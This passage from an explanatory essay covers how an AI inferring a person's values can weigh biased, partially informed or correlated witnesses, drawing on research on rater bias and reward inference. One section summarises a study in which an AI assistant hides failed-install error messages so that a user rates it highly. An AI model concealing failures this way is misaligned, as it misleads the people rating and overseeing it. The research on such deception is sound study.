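The second policy gives more weight to witnesses who have been right before. Suppose the AI checks ten facts about the woman's life, and the husband gets nine right, the friend seven and the sister four. Weighting their accounts in proportion to these scores gives +0.68. This helps if some witnesses know her better than others. But the husband may remember every date correctly and still flatter her, so a witness who is accurate about facts may not be accurate about her values.

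If the AI can't check the answers, it could estimate each rater's reliability from patterns of agreement among raters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains the standard method, the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. A program guesses the right answers and uses those guesses to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then uses those rates to improve its guesses, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. The method needs many questions or many people, and like the three-witness calculation, it can go wrong if the raters' errors are related.

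If observers' errors are not independent, the AI may have to settle for a range of estimates. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) studies what we can infer from raters' answers when their errors may be related in any way, provided that other evidence limits how often they err. Suppose 80 per cent of husbands call their wives generous, and earlier studies suggest that husbands say this of 95 per cent of generous wives and 40 to 60 per cent of the others. The true share of generous wives then lies between 57 and 73 per cent, and interviewing more husbands would not narrow the range.

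### Correcting for a slant the developer specifies

A developer who thinks that husbands and friends rate a person too favorably, and that estranged sisters rate her too harshly, could program the AI to correct for these biases. If the AI subtracts 0.5 from the husband's rating and 0.3 from the friend's, and adds 0.3 to the sister's, the average falls to +0.23.

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied the similar problem of inferring people's goals from biased behaviour. Their results are also relevant to biased witnesses, although they come mostly from simulations.

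A biased person's values can be easier to infer than an unbiased person's. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated drivers who had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned far ahead merged in the same way however much they liked speed, so their driving didn't show how much they liked it. Short-sighted drivers who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. An AI that knew how short-sighted the drivers were had to infer which of four possible preferences each one had. It gave the true preference an average probability (geometric mean) of about 50 per cent for the short-sighted drivers, compared with 25 per cent for the far-sighted ones.

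A witness who exaggerates could be more useful to the AI than a tactful one. A tactful friend may call everyone "kind", so the AI learns nothing from the word. A friend who exaggerates may call a fairly kind woman "nice" and a very kind one "a saint", and an AI that knows about the exaggeration can tell the two women apart.

This benefit depends on the AI having the right model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues' AI treated a systematically biased person as someone who made only random mistakes, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior. By the same reasoning, an AI that interviews a flattering husband and assumes he is honest but forgetful could reach worse conclusions than if it hadn't interviewed him. But the AI often did better when it knew the type of bias, even if it misjudged how strong the bias was.

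### How small errors in the model of a person spread

No developer will model a witness's bias exactly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of a person can lead to an arbitrarily wrong conclusion about her goals. But the proof uses a contrived example, in which the person behaves strangely at exactly the points the AI observes.

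They also proved that under a further condition, the error in the conclusion grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition is that as a person comes to want something more, an action that has become less attractive to her never becomes attractive again. In one test, ten volunteers played a game where they had to land a spacecraft. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the AI's model of the players improved, so did its estimate of where they were trying to land.

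For the woman's husband, the condition would mean roughly that the more generous she was, the more generous he would say she was. It would fail if, beyond some point, he resented how much she gave away and called her careless instead. The AI might then mistake a very generous woman for an irresponsible one.

Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They show that the usual models can fail badly after even a slight error about how actions lead to outcomes, or after the errors about patience described earlier. The two papers are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that one set of goals fits the behaviour best, while Skalse and Abate study cases where several fit equally well. A better model of the husband is therefore likely to help, but it can't be relied on where his account would fit women with different values.

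Mistakes about what options a person had can be especially harmful. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a robot doesn't realise that a shopper couldn't judge a cheaper product on its merits, and concludes that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, such a mistake makes the robot learn the opposite of what the person wants. The sister might say that the woman never visited their dying father, but if the hospital allowed no visitors, the woman's absence isn't evidence of whether she cared.

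### When a witness saw only part of what happened

A husband can be honest and still mislead an AI about his wife's values, because he saw only part of her life. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in people who rate AI systems. In one of its examples, an AI assistant fails to install some software and hides the error messages. The user sees a clean log and rates the assistant highly, which rewards it for hiding the failure.

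*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes working out what the rater believed had happened and applying the rating to that. It cites an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Their approval was good evidence that they wanted the hand to grasp the ball, even though it hadn't.

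Suppose a husband says his wife is devoted because she spent every Saturday with her mother, but her calendar shows that she spent half of them at the office. His praise shows what he considers devotion, but the AI has to judge her by what she did. It should ask him separately what he saw, what she told him and what he assumed.

Even a perfect model of the husband's beliefs may not be enough to recover the woman's values. Lang and colleagues prove that if two outcomes look the same to a rater, even unlimited feedback may not reveal how much the rater values each. Similarly, if the woman came home equally late whether she had been helping a colleague or drinking with one, her husband's account can't show which she did more often.

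Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears if the situations a rater judges are varied enough to separate everything the rater cares about. An AI would likewise need accounts of occasions when, for example, the woman's affection and duty favored different choices. The practical evidence is still slight. In four toy tests, Lang and colleagues found that allowing for the rater's limited view led to the best action three times, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. The standard method never led to the best action.

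### Learning the slant from data

A developer could have the AI learn how witnesses err instead of guessing it in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with twelve kinds of simulated people who moved around a grid looking for rewards. Some kinds were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and six of the twelve also made random slips. The AI inferred what each person wanted and then acted on it. The table shows the average share of the maximum possible reward it earned.

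| What the AI did about biases | Share of the greatest possible reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people always choose best | 67% |
| Assumed that people choose well but sometimes slip | 80% |
| Learned the biases, starting from the assumption that people are roughly sensible | 86% |
| Learned the biases from cases where it knew what people wanted | 90% |
| Learned the biases with no such help | 3% |

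Learning worked better than either fixed assumption, but only with help. The last row fits the theorem that behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes. The neural network that learned the biases also planned imprecisely, so for people who really did make the best choices, the learned models earned about 87 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for an exact model. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI systems would need a middle way between learning everything and relying on known biases.

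Researchers could measure witnesses' biases in families where everyone can still answer, just as they use cases with known goals. Suppose they compare witnesses' reports with women's own questionnaire answers and find that husbands rate their wives 0.2 too high, friends rate them 0.1 too high and estranged sisters rate them 1.2 too low. Correcting the three accounts by these amounts gives +0.70. The developer who guessed the corrections made the husband's too large and the sister's much too small.

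The questionnaires are essential. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raters' votes can reveal how biased each rater is compared with the others, if their judgements overlap enough, but not how much bias they all share. In this example, the witnesses' reports alone, however many there were, would show only that husbands' ratings average 1.4 higher than estranged sisters'. Husbands might be accurate and sisters 1.4 too harsh, which would put the woman at +0.9, or sisters might be accurate and husbands 1.4 too kind, which would put her at −0.5.

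Someone therefore has to choose a reference point. Ferrara and colleagues suggest either keeping the model's original rate of using the feature or setting a target rate, and they call the choice "a normative decision". With a reference point, their method removed 81 to 95 per cent of the bias they had planted. With 227 real raters who tended to favour longer answers, it removed about half of the resulting increase in length. The method corrects only for biases that the developer has named. When the raters had two biases and the developer named one, the other remained and the first was only partly corrected.

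A learned correction also assumes that the woman's witnesses resemble those in the study. Estranged sisters who agree to take part in research may be less bitter than those who refuse.

### Disagreement is evidence too

The husband's and sister's accounts differ by 2.1 standard deviations. If the AI assumes that each account is typically off by about 0.5, it should expect a gap this large in only about 3 pairs of witnesses in 1,000. It should therefore suspect that its assumption is wrong for at least one of them. Averaging the two accounts would put the woman at +0.15, which is not close to either.

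*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes a woman called Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say it to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. An AI that trusts both what she says and what she does, and multiplies the probabilities from each, ends up with answers that fit neither. The paper recommends that the AI instead become less certain and keep its options open until it can learn more.

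Researchers used a simulated kitchen to test several ways for an AI to combine conflicting sources about what a person, Alice, wants. If one source favours cake and the other toast, the AI should make dough, which both require, and then stop. But if both sources might be partly wrong and Alice might want pasta, it should leave the flour alone, because pasta can't be made from dough. An AI that allows for more error in its sources can therefore do less for the person until it learns more about what they want.

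If the woman's husband wants to sell her house and her sister says she would never have agreed, the family could rent it out for a year while the AI tries to find out why the two accounts differ. Both could be right, since the woman may have treated her husband and her sister differently.

### When ten friends agree

A value-learning system also needs to explain why observers agree. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the woman was generous and, independently, a 30 per cent chance that her friends all repeat a flattering story. If they repeat the story, they all call her generous. Otherwise, each friend has a 90 per cent chance of calling her generous if she was and a 20 per cent chance if she wasn't.

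| Friends who all say she was generous | Chance she was, ignoring the story | Chance she was, allowing for the story |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 68% |
| 3 | 99% | 73% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 64% |

Ten identical answers are weaker evidence than three, because ten friends who judged for themselves would probably have disagreed at some point. After three identical answers, one equally accurate witness who had never heard the story would be much more useful than seven more friends. The chance that the woman is generous would rise to 92 per cent if the witness also called her generous, and fall to 25 per cent if the witness said the opposite.

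Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, built a system on this principle to check the labels that people and AI models give to data. It tracks the probability of each combination of whether the label is right and whether the judges share a bias. It then chooses whether to accept the label, have another judge check it, get a new label, ask for a final ruling or leave the question unresolved. Yang and colleagues prove that a system that treats judges as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. They also show that getting a new label can help when further checks don't.

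In the case of the woman's family, a check would be to ask a colleague whether she was generous. It would be closer to a new label to ask the colleague what the woman did when someone at work fell ill, without mentioning generosity, and to have someone who hasn't heard the other accounts interpret the answer.

The measured benefits are modest so far. Where shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, tracking the two possibilities together reduced the expected loss from errors and checking by an average of 4.65 per cent, compared with tracking them separately. The method also needs figures like the 30 per cent above, and it can't detect a bias that nobody thought to include. Leaving a question open can also cause problems, because doctors may have to treat the woman tomorrow.

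Still, keeping several explanations open seems the best default. Studies of living families could supply the starting estimates, and the AI could give the family a single answer when all its explanations support the same action.

### The AI is a witness too

An AI that reads the woman's messages has its own expectations. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, gave four language models two medical cases without information about what the patient wanted. On a scale from 1 (cautious) to 5 (aggressive), recommendations averaged 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.0 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro. When Basu added a statement of the patient's values, the models always acknowledged it, but on average they moved their recommendations by only 13 to 27 per cent of the largest possible amount.

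This was a small pilot in which the models rated their own recommendations, and newer models have since replaced them. A modest shift may also be right for some patients. Still, the pilot shows that the advice a family receives could depend on which model the hospital bought.

A model's bias affects everyone whose messages it reads, while the husband's affects only one woman. In the chatbot study, a model tended to understate how much people valued tradition. Suppose a widely used model understated this by 0.3 standard deviations for everyone. It would wrongly place about 118,000 of every million people below the average and none above it. A million husbands might make larger errors, but at least some of those errors would cancel out.

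Asking several models is a weak safeguard if they learned from similar data. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) warns that AI agents built on the same model can create a false majority and proposes counting each such group as roughly one vote.

Developers could measure a model's slant by testing it on living volunteers. Each volunteer would provide old messages, name a few witnesses and fill in a values questionnaire that the AI doesn't see. The AI would estimate each volunteer's values, and researchers would average its errors for each value across volunteers. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, 400 volunteers are enough to measure the average error to within about 0.1. Researchers would need about that many from each group they wanted to check, such as very religious people, and would have to repeat the test for every new model.

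The synthetic test in *ABC-Align* (2026) uses an AI teacher with a bias of a chosen size, so the researchers know the right answers. They wouldn't know them for real volunteers. If volunteers describe themselves too favourably, a model calibrated to their self-reports would learn to flatter people in the same way, so researchers would need measures of behaviour as well. People willing to hand over ten years of messages may also be unusual.

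### Does correction silence the witness?

A husband who lived with a woman for years says she was generous. If the AI reports that she was only moderately generous because its developer believes husbands flatter their wives, it has replaced his account with the developer's opinion of husbands. He might be unusually frank. If he insists, the AI could treat his insistence as more flattery, and then nothing he says could change its estimate.

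But averaging also assumes that observers are unbiased. Ferrara and colleagues show that the standard training method is a special case of theirs in which every rater's bias is zero. Likewise, an AI that takes the husband's account at face value assumes he is unbiased, which is hard to believe given the evidence on affection and projection. Developers have to make some assumption about observers' biases, but this doesn't justify any particular correction.

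To make its view easier to challenge, the AI should give the family the husband's own words, its estimate with and without the correction, and the evidence behind the correction. It should also judge his statements one by one. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that discount every answer given in situations where people tend to be biased, because some of those answers avoid the bias. Ferrara and colleagues' method gives more weight to judgements that go against a rater's bias. If the husband admits that his wife once refused to lend her mother money, the AI should give that more weight than his general praise.
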